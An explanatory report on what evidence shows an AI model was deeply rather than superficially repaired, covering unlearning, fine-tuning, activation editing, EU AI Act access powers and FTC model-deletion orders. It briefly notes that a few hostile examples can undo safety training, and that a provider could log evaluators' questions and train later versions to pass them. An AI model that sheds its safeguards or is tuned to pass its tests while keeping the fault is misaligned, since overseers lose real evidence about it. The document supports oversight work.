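# Regulatory proof that an AI model has been deeply changed, and whether evidence from inside the model can supply it

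## Surface and deep changes to an AI model

A public authority may order the company behind an artificial intelligence (AI) model, known in law as the provider, to correct a fault such as treating people unfairly, revealing private data or helping with a crime. The provider can make a surface change, such as adding a filter that catches the bad answers, or a deep change, which alters what the model has learned. Either repair may stop the bad answers in every case that anyone tries, so the two can look the same from outside. An authority that wants the model itself changed therefore needs evidence that distinguishes them. The assessor, who judges that evidence, may be an official, an independent expert or a notified body (an organisation that an EU state appoints to check products against the law).

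A surface change alters the model's outputs in the tested cases but leaves most of what caused the fault in place. "Deep change" has at least four meanings, and a repair can satisfy one but fail another.

### What training leaves behind

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection's strength is a number called its weight. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then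 prepares the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a smaller set of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and developers score them and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

After training, the weights stay fixed until somebody changes them. Activations are the numbers that the units compute as an input passes through the layers, so they are new each time. Certain patterns of activation come to represent things, and these patterns are called internal representations. In an image model, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to faces. A language model may form a representation of French, seniority at work or a person's ethnicity without any developer having asked for it. The weights contain no index of what the model has learned. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine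 Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that nobody can find a fact among the weights and delete it like a row in a database.

People usually use an AI model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software that checks content. A provider can therefore fix a visible fault without changing the model.

### A model that screens job applications

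Suppose a company sells a language model that scores job applications from 1 to 100, and employers use the scores to draw up shortlists. The European Commission's guidance page *Employment* classes tools that score and rank CVs as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, even if recruiters can overrule them. The duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Suppose an authority then finds that the model gives lower scores when a CV suggests a certain ethnicity. The company submits a modified model and says that the underlying cause of the fault is gone.

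The mechanism in this invented case also occurs in real models. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Eighteen language models still tended to favour the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, so removing names from CVs clearly does not eliminate bias. The line listing languages was the strongest clue to ethnicity. When asked to infer ethnicity, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.13 when that line and the other clues were missing.

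An assessor should not assume which way a bias runs, though. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how fourteen models treated White-coded and Black-coded names. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured the White-coded names by about two percentage points, while every model released from July 2024 onward showed either no significant gap or one favouring the Black-coded names. A repair can overshoot, and a test for only the old bias will miss a new one in the opposite direction.

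### The repairs, from shallow to deep

| Repair | What it alters | In the screening case |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The system | Software holds back a score if the same CV without its language line gets a different one |
| Changed instructions | The system | A standing text tells the model to disregard languages and community activities |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Further training on pairs of CVs that differ only in ethnic clues and carry equal scores |
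| Unlearning | Usually the weights | Training meant to cancel the influence of biased hiring decisions |
| Direct editing | The weights, or the activations during each run | The provider locates the pattern that encodes ethnicity and neutralises it |
| Retraining | Everything: the result is a new model | The provider trains again without the biased decisions |
| Withdrawal | What is in use | Employers return to an older model or to human readers |

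A filter has to recognise what it blocks, so the system as a whole still contains that knowledge even if the model has lost it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of software that blocks pictures of Spiderman.

The main attraction of instructions is that they are quick to change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt (the text that the system adds to every request) late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that it would also revise its training methods and build more guardrails. Unlike the new prompt and the rollback, the promised change in training bears on what future models learn. Instructions also look fragile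 in hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that anti-bias prompts fail once the test includes realistic details about the employer, whereas an edit to the activations remained effective.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but how deep the change goes is disputed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes the "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some post-training alters a model's visible responses more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds evidence consistent with this in selected models, but notes that nobody has shown that post-training affects only style.

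Unlearning is the name for methods that try to make a trained model lose the influence of chosen data, knowledge or abilities. The basic recipe, gradient ascent, runs training backwards: it adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted material. Left to itself this can wreck the model, so developers usually minimise a sum of two terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

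where the first falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material, the second falls as it stays good at everything else, and λ sets the balance. Other methods under the same name train the model to answer "I don't know", or push its activations on a topic towards random values. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, sort them all by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress it, and then point to findings that many methods of the removing kind seem to work by suppression anyway. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still counts guarantees of forgetting among the open problems. When a provider says that it has "unlearned" something, the assessor has learned what the provider was trying to do.

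Direct editing changes particular weights or activations without putting the model through the general training loop. A provider may prune weights that it links to the fault, or subtract from the weights a difference computed with the help of a second model. It may also leave the weights alone and correct the activations every time the model runs. The model then behaves as if it had been deeply repaired while the correction is switched on, but anyone who copies only the weights gets the original model.

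Researchers call retraining without the offending data the "gold standard", a term that Bogen and colleagues deliberately keep in quotation marks. Retraining guarantees that the removed records have no influence on the new weights, but it guarantees nothing about outputs. A model trained without a certain phone number can still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Retraining is also very expensive, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone must also decide what to leave out, for example whether to exclude only licensed pictures of Spiderman or also pictures of children in Spiderman costumes.

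A model can keep much of a skill even when its makers remove the relevant data from its training. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. The filtered model scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the filtering (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026). The filtered model still beat its predecessor. Presumably a model that programs very well has most of what it needs to attack programs, even without hacking data.

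Withdrawing a model is the bluntest remedy, and it works only while the provider controls the copies. A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them for download.

### Four meanings of "deep"

Researchers use "deep" in different ways. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026), unlearning is deep when the forgotten material is missing from the model's internal features and not just from its answers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says "true forgetting" must also withstand an attacker who has the weights, and calls it an open challenge. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls safety training shallow partly because as few as ten hostile examples can undo it. A provider who says a model was changed "at the root" could mean any of these, so it helps to split "deep" into four properties.

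Breadth means the new behaviour holds in situations unlike those used to train or test it. Durability means the behaviour survives further training and other ordinary modifications. Internal change means the representation or computation behind the fault is gone, or the model no longer uses it. Retraining equivalence means nobody can tell the model apart from one that never learned the unwanted thing.

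The last can be defined mathematically. Ren and colleagues write $p_u$ for the probabilities that the modified model gives to its possible outputs and $p^*$ for those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. Unlearning means making the distance $D(p_u, p^*)$ as small as possible. This definition compares only outputs, so two models could satisfy it and still compute their answers differently. Also, $p^*$ is usually unknown, because unlearning is meant to avoid the retraining that would reveal it.

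Variations on the screening case show that a repair can have one property without another. Suppose the provider fine-tunes the model on CVs from every trade and dozens of countries, and the penalty disappears in every kind of application tested. If the penalty returns when an employer trains its own copy on two hundred past decisions, the repair had breadth without durability. Or suppose an early layer still marks applicants down for their ethnicity and a later layer adds the same amount back. Every score is fair, but the model still computes the penalty each time, so the repair has breadth without internal change. The provider might instead remove the penalty from every kind of application by teaching the model to ignore languages. That repair has breadth without retraining equivalence, because an interpreter no longer gets credit for speaking Arabic, which a model that had never seen the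 biased decisions would give her.

Durability is also separable from the other properties. If the compensating layer sits in a part of the network that customers cannot retrain, the scores will stay fair through every update while the marking-down continues underneath, so the model has durability without internal change. A model can have retraining equivalence without durability. If the provider retrains from scratch without the biased decisions, the new model has retraining equivalence by construction, but it will learn the same bias as soon as an employer fine-tunes it on skewed records.

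The last pair, internal change and retraining equivalence, is the one people most often confuse. Suppose the provider erases every trace of ethnicity from the activations. This changes the model internally, but it also makes the model different from a retrained one, which would still learn from ordinary text which communities tend to speak Tamil. Gao and colleagues measured the opposite combination in image classifiers. They trained a network from scratch on nine of ten classes of picture. The network never named the missing class, but a simple classifier trained on its activations recognised that class 77% of the time, compared with 94% for a network trained on all ten, because features learned from the other pictures were enough to identify it. Language models may differ in degree, but they also learn features that serve many purposes.

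### What the authority wants changed

Sometimes an authority wants a safeguard added without anything being removed from the model. For example, the model should refuse certain requests, or the system should send doubtful scores to a person. The safeguard needs to be broad, because users rephrase their requests, and durable, because customers modify what they buy. Internal change and retraining equivalence are irrelevant here. A filter may work well as long as the provider runs the system, but it is a poor solution for published weights because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.

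Removing data or knowledge is a different matter, and the right standard depends on the complaint. If the provider had no right to use someone's records, the problem is their influence on the weights, so retraining equivalence is the natural test. Bogen and colleagues think that suppressing outputs would probably not satisfy a law that expressly required removal. If the worry is that the model can explain how to make a poison, its training history matters much less than whether anyone can still get the explanation from it. The change then needs to be broad and durable, and it also needs to be internal wherever outsiders can access the weights. The Kimi figures suggest that retraining equivalence could even be misleading in this case.

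The screening model has a faulty disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way to a whole class of inputs. Deleting one set of records may not cure it, because a model can absorb the same association from ordinary text, and a retrained model may be biased too. Breadth comes first, because the next applicant's CV will not have been in any test. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the possible inputs are practically unlimited, so a finite set of tests exposes symptoms and not root causes. Internal change matters mainly because it could overcome that limit. If the model no longer uses ethnicity in reaching a score, there is reason to trust it on CVs that nobody has tried. It may still be able to recognise ethnicity, and requiring it to lose that ability would be stricter and could make it worse at judging translators.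 Durability matters as soon as employers can train their own copies. Read literally, "gone at the root" is a claim about internal change alone, though the provider presumably wants the authority to take it as a claim about breadth and durability too.

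## What AI law lets authorities demand

An authority may need three legal powers to obtain proof of a deep change, and a law can grant one without the others. The authority must be able to require a result, for example that the screening model stops penalising applicants for their ethnicity, and to require the provider to supply evidence of that result. If the evidence concerns weights or activations, the authority may also need access to the model's internals, because it can hardly check such measurements from outside.

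The EU's AI Act grants all three powers in some form but spreads them over several bodies. It has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as hiring, and another for general-purpose AI models such as GPT-5, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build products on. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale obey EU law, supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the AI Office is also the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. The screening company would therefore answer to the AI Office if it had trained such a model itself, and to a national authority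 if it had built on someone else's.

### When the high-risk rules apply

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The enforcement powers were not postponed. Authorities have held them since 2 August 2026 but have few high-risk duties to enforce.

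The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This gives some providers a legal reason to prefer a shallow repair. If the screening company sells its tool before December 2027, retraining the model in 2028 may well bring the tool under the full set of high-risk rules. Adding an instruction or a small filter is less likely to do so.

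### Ordering a result

The provider is the first party responsible for repairing a system. Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authority what it has done.

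An authority can also start the process. Under *Article 79* of the Act (European Commission online edition), a national authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a danger must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it must order "all appropriate corrective actions", withdrawal or recall. *Article 82* covers a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, and requires the provider to ensure that the system "no longer presents that risk". Both articles describe an outcome but don't specify how to achieve it.

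However, Article 79 allows at most 15 working days for the correction, which favours shallow methods. In that time, a provider can add a filter, change the instructions, fine-tune the model or return to an older version, but it cannot pre-train a large model again. An authority that wants a deep repair will probably have to take the system off the market first and assess the new model when it is ready.

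If the provider does not take "adequate" corrective action in time, the authority must restrict the system or remove it from the national market. An authority could use the word "adequate" to argue that a change is too shallow. It could reject a filter because employers can switch it off, or light fine-tuning because the bias comes back when a customer retrains the model, but it would need evidence for either claim.

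A repair can also trigger a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the high-risk requirements. Article 43 requires one after every "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Because this definition depends on planning and compliance, it is a poor measure of how deeply a model has changed. An unplanned filter could count as a substantial modification, while an update that rewrites millions of weights might not if the system keeps learning in use and the provider described the update in advance. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, although an operating system has nothing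 to do with what a model has learned. For a hiring tool, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, without a notified body.

Among the high-risk rules, only *Annex VII* prescribes a deep repair. Under this annex, which governs assessments by notified bodies, a system whose training data fail the Act's requirements must be retrained before the provider applies again. This comes close to demanding retraining equivalence, but the annex contains no test of whether retraining removed what the system learned from the bad data. The clause covers some biometric systems, and Article 43 extends it to products such as medical devices. It does not cover hiring tools, because notified bodies do not assess them.

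The underlying duty on data, Article 10 of the Act, does cover hiring. It requires providers to examine their training data for bias and to take measures against it. An authority could argue that a filter leaves this breach in place, because the model still retains what it learned from the biased decisions. No authority can have made this argument about a hiring tool yet, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

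Elsewhere the legislators have treated shallow and deep repairs as equals. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. A general image generator breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A recital lists data cleaning and refusal training alongside output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards. The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the harmful output, even when users try foreseeable ways round them that need no significant technical modification. This requirement is mainly for breadth, with a little durability. It presumably doesn't cover someone who downloads the weights and trains the safeguards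 away, since that is a significant technical modification, but under the recital, providers should also consider how they release a system when they correct misuse.

### Demanding evidence

The provider's technical documentation is the usual evidence. *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, and three of its points bear on what goes on inside a model:

- Point 2(b) covers how the system and its algorithms work in outline, what its designers set it to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters".
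- Point 2(e) covers human oversight, including technical measures that help the people using the system to interpret its outputs.
- Point 2(f) covers changes that the provider has planned in advance, and how the system will stay compliant after them.

None of these is a measurement of internal representations. A provider can explain what each parameter does in a scoring formula with ten factors, but nobody can do that for billions of weights, so most providers will presumably describe only the design. A short explanation beside each score would satisfy point 2(e), which helps a recruiter but may not match the model's computation. The annex is more useful as a record of the repair, because it also requires signed and dated test reports, including tests for discrimination, and a description of the relevant changes over the system's life.

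Under Annex VII, the assessor, called a notified body, may demand further evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. The AI Office can order a provider to bring a system into compliance and to say what measures it will take, and the provider must describe those measures afterwards. False or misleading answers can lead to a fine. The European Parliament and Council also allow daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for a company that ignores the order. However, "We fine-tuned the model on balanced CVs" would count as a description of a measure, and the clause requiring that description does not require proof that the measure worked at any particular depth in the model.

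An assessor needs both the original and the modified model to show that a model has changed, but the law only partly protects the original. *Article 73* covers serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the article does not require it to wait for permission or keep a copy of the old weights. The AI Office can go further for the systems it supervises by ordering a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Weights are data on any ordinary reading, but an authority that expects a dispute about how deeply a model was changed should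 name them in its first letter.

Tests for ethnic bias are also difficult because they may require data about real people's ethnicity, which EU law protects as a special category. The amended Act lets providers use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including invented data, would not be enough. The provider may not share the data with other parties and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, so it may lose its best test set just when it announces the correction. Invented CVs avoid this problem, and an authority can keep them and run them again.

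### Looking inside a high-risk system

Article 74 limits what national authorities may access, and Annex VII sets different limits for notified bodies.

| Assessor | What the law names | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Training and test data; as a last resort, the trained models and their parameters | All other reasonable means have proved insufficient; the body gives reasons; trade-secret law applies |
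| National authority | Documentation, training and test data; as a last resort, source code | The code is necessary to assess conformity, and other tests and checks have run out or proved insufficient |
| AI Office, for the systems it supervises | "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" | No last-resort condition in that clause |

Annex VII names parameters, which in a neural network are mainly the weights, so a notified body can in principle get the material needed for internal evidence. Article 74 gives national authorities a right to source code but does not mention parameters, so a provider could plausibly argue that this right does not include the weights. The source code of a language model is the program that trains or runs it, and it reveals very little about what the model has learned.

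Article 74 also gives national authorities the powers in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. These include demanding technical data about a product, obtaining samples under a false identity and reverse-engineering them. If the screening company ships its model to employers, an authority could buy a copy and study its activations while it scores CVs. The authority would learn much less if the model ran only on the company's own servers, because it could then buy only the model's answers.

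The clause for the AI Office looks broadest, but how far it reaches is uncertain. The amending regulation bars the Office from using a general power to get around the limits on a more specific one. A company could therefore insist that the Office meet Article 74's conditions for source code before asking for it. That argument would be harder to make about weights, which Article 74 does not mention.

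Often the company that must answer for a system does not have the model's weights. A small firm may build a screening tool on a general-purpose model that it reaches only over the internet. The amended Act requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply, but that agreement may not cover the weights. If the national authority cannot proceed because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75 allows it to ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. It may provide documents or test results, but the article does not guarantee access to the model itself.

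### General-purpose models

The European Commission's power to enforce the duties of companies with the most advanced models began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), in Springlex's copy of the Act, allows the Commission to request the provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Results from a company's own probes or relearning tests could fall under "additional information" if the company has them.

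The Commission can also have the model examined, a power that goes further than anything in the high-risk rules. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send requests to a model, and through other technical means "including source code", but it does not mention weights.

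The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills that gap. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). An evaluation under the regulation would go roughly as follows.

The Commission first adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and deadline for access. It may set a minimum connection speed, which matters when a test involves hundreds of thousands of requests. Article 2 lists what the access may include. One item is the model weights. With a copy of these, an expert can run a relearning test, which briefly retrains the modified model to see how fast the old behaviour returns. Another item is access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation does not define "system state",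 but the term most obviously refers to activations. Probes inspect activations and activation patching modifies them, so the clause covers the two main techniques for internal evidence.

Access may also extend to everything the provider's employees can reach. If the company's own researchers can study the original model's activations, the Commission can request the same access. The provider must remove any technical or other constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission may also have the provider switch off logging, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Otherwise, the company could record the evaluators' questions and train the next version to answer them.

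The experts must be independent of the provider. The Commission looks at shared owners, staff and resources, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These criteria could exclude many of the people who know these methods best, since the leading AI companies employ or pay a large share of them. The provider may object to an expert but has no veto under the regulation.

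The power to require a result is narrower. Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measure from a provider. It can request compliance with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and legal representation. It can request measures to reduce a danger, but only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A bias against some job applicants would count as a systemic risk only if it spread very widely, so the Commission has the strongest right to look inside a model but can rarely order this kind of fault repaired in the model itself.

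In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely at first sight. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could hold back a dangerous model while experts examine the repair.

Article 6 of the implementing regulation is the closest thing to a legal rule on durability. It lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if the measures it requested prove ineffective, if the provider breaks a binding commitment, or if the closing decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission could therefore reopen a case if a model relearned a dangerous skill after a few hours of training, or if the decision to close the case had relied on a false statement that the skill was gone. The clause contains a small drafting error, since it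 cites Article 93(3) for the requested measures and that provision concerns only commitments. The error is unlikely to protect a provider whose repair has failed, because the list of reasons for reopening is open-ended.

### The Code of Practice

Companies with the most advanced models can also sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. In Measure 5.1, signatories promise safety mitigations that hold up under adversarial pressure, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, which amounts to a promise of durability. Under Appendix 3.3, evaluators try to break a mitigation as well as checking that it works.

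Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluators may need, including activations and gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would alter the model's output. Researchers use gradients to find the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour and to build attacks on the network. The Code therefore explicitly names the data on which internal evidence is based, but it leaves the signatory to decide when evaluators need that data.

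The Code has less legal force than the regulations. According to the European Parliament and Council, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. The Code's safety commitments also cover only systemic risks, which again excludes most faults like the one in the screening model. An authority dealing with such a fault could still use the Code's wording, and a provider that had signed the Code would find it awkward to call a fine-tuning test unreasonable.

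### Bills before the US Congress

The United States has no federal law with comparable powers, but members of Congress have made three major proposals. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Blocking would give the government some control over results, but only bluntly, because it could stop a release without specifying a repair.

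Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a provider repairing a model would have no fixed target to meet. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which would put the burden of producing evidence on the company. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The evaluators could ask to see internal tests as they happen, but being on site would not by itself give them the right to read a model's activations. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

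### How far the powers reach inside a model

Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation mentions internal representations or explicitly requires a repair to be deep, though retraining under Annex VII comes close to an exception. An authority that wants internal evidence must therefore base its demand on general terms such as "adequate" corrective action, "further evidence" or access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". These terms are broad enough to cover probes, relearning tests and activation patching, but the authority has to justify each step.

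The first limit is proportionality: EU authorities may not demand more than their purpose requires. The last-resort conditions in Article 74 and Annex VII are strict versions of that principle. What an authority can justify demanding then depends largely on how it words the result it wants. If it orders equal scores on 10,000 pairs of test CVs, anyone can check compliance from the scores, so the company can reasonably refuse to hand over its weights. But no finite set of CVs can prove that a model has stopped using ethnicity for every applicant, so an authority that orders this has a reason to look inside the model.

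The strength of that reason depends on the test methods. Weights are worth a great deal to the company, and it is hard to call access to them necessary if the available tests could not show whether the penalty was gone. A provider's lawyers will ask how often a probe gives a wrong answer and what a clean result would prove, so the authority needs those answers before it makes the request.

Trade-secret protection limits who may see the evidence more than whether an authority can obtain it. Article 74 binds authorities to confidentiality, and the implementing regulation requires outside experts to keep the provider's information secure. Only Annex VII makes access to the model itself subject to trade-secret law, so a provider has some room to resist a notified body's request for access. A leak of the model's weights could not be undone, so a provider can reasonably ask for strict conditions,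 such as testing on its own premises.

An authority may also be unable to keep its tests secret from the provider. Before the European Commission fines a provider, it must let the provider see the documents behind the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. If those documents contain other parties' secrets, the Commission can restrict the full versions to outside lawyers and technical experts who do not work for the provider. An expert's report on a failed repair would normally be among the documents, and it may reveal which CVs or internal measurements exposed the fault. The provider needs those details to contest the finding, but they would also help it build a repair that passes only that test.

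## What authorities have accepted as proof of a changed or deleted model

Authorities that order a company to destroy a model have usually accepted a sworn statement that the model is gone. When a company repairs a model and keeps it in use, authorities look at test results or wait to see whether the harm returns. None of the authorities discussed here appears to have relied on measurements of weights or activations, though European data protection law comes close to calling for them.

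### Everalbum

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a history of the remedy by the law firm Mintz, reports that Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms built on it. The remedy achieves this once the company no longer has the model, whatever the model had learned.

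The Everalbum case has an unusually full public record. Everalbum ran a photo storage app, Ever, and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which took effect in May 2021, gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the face embeddings of users who had not agreed to them, along with every model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. A face embedding is a list of numbers computed from a picture of a face, so in a neural network it is a stored copy of some of the model's activations. The phrase "in whole or in part" covers a model trained mostly on public pictures and only fine-tuned on customers' faces, but it is less clear whether it covers a new model that learned from the old one's answers.

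Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, for each deletion. The order does not require a list of the deleted models, a technical test or an outside check. The FTC can demand further sworn reports and records on ten days' notice, interview staff who agree to talk, and send investigators posing as customers. A false statement would most likely have been discovered through an employee, an old training log or a customer who still had a copy of the model.

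Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, signed its compliance report in May 2022. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* recounts that the FTC had agreed to publish the report after a privacy group requested it. The report's only sentence on deletion says that the company submitted its statements on time, but the statements are not attached. The exhibits are more than thirty acknowledgments from staff that they had received the order.

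In the report, Paravision also states that it did not train the technology it now sells on any data from the Ever app. This claim matters more than the first to anyone who has to judge a replacement model. Paravision says its data came from public datasets, consenting employees and suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area. If that is true, and if the company did not start from the old weights, the new models have retraining equivalence by construction. Mintz writes that the report demonstrates that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but strictly it shows only that the chief executive swore that this happened.

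An outsider could have tested the claim about training data, at least roughly, with a membership inference attack. This estimates whether a model was trained on a particular record, often from how confidently the model handles it. The test needs some of the original photos, and the order required the company to delete many of them before the models. But the order also let the company keep material that a government agency requested, so the FTC could have secured a sample first. An authority that wants to check a deletion later should secure a sample before the deadline for deleting the data.

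### Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system misidentified customers in a discriminatory way and that some of them faced store bans and police reports as a result. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using such systems in its shops for five years. It also gave the company 45 days to delete the pictures and any models derived from them, and required a sworn statement confirming the deletion.

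This order also required Rite Aid to identify the third parties that had received the pictures or models, tell them to delete the material, demand written confirmation and forward the replies to the FTC. The confirmations did not have to be sworn, and the clause excludes government bodies. The FTC would learn if a recipient refused or ignored the request, but it would have few ways to catch one that confirmed deletion but kept the files.

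The same order sets a much stricter standard for any biometric surveillance system that Rite Aid is still allowed to use, or adopts after the ban. The company must test the system before deployment and at least once a year, under conditions that closely replicate real use. It must measure how often the system is wrong by checking matches against other evidence, such as identity documents, and determine whether the error rate varies with race, sex, age or disability. It must also review where the training data came from and whom they represent. The company may not use the system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the results are likely to be accurate.

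Rite Aid runs these tests itself. The independent assessments mentioned in an FTC press release cover the company's information security programme. The release also mentions a yearly certification from the chief executive. Still, the order requires measured error rates for new models but only an oath for the old ones. A practical reason for the difference is that a deleted model leaves nothing to test. That reason does not apply to a company that repairs its model instead of deleting it, because the assessor can run the model and count its errors.

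### OkCupid and Clarifai

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a company that trained face recognition models on them. The FTC alleged that this broke OkCupid's privacy promises and that OkCupid and its affiliate Match concealed it for years, including by trying to obstruct the investigation. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the settlement filed in court on 30 March 2026, forbids the companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data and requires sworn compliance reports from them, but it contains no deletion clause.

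Clarifai was not a party to the case, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing, but it deleted the material anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, that it had also destroyed any model it had built with the photos and had not passed the data to anyone else. The public knows of this second statement from her office's description of it. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

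Clarifai's reported statement about deleting the models is weaker evidence than Paravision's, because the FTC had not ordered the deletion and a reader cannot tell which models the statement covers. After twelve years, what happened to the models' successors probably matters more. A developer may start a new model from an old one's weights or use the old model to label new pictures, and Clarifai's reported statement does not establish whether it did either. An order modelled on Rite Aid's could at least have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai for written confirmation that covered derived models.

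### The FTC's position in 2026

The FTC now seems less inclined to order deletion. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He said all options remained available, but "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Hughes and Whitford note that the agency's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either, whereas deletion was a common remedy under the previous chair, Lina Khan.

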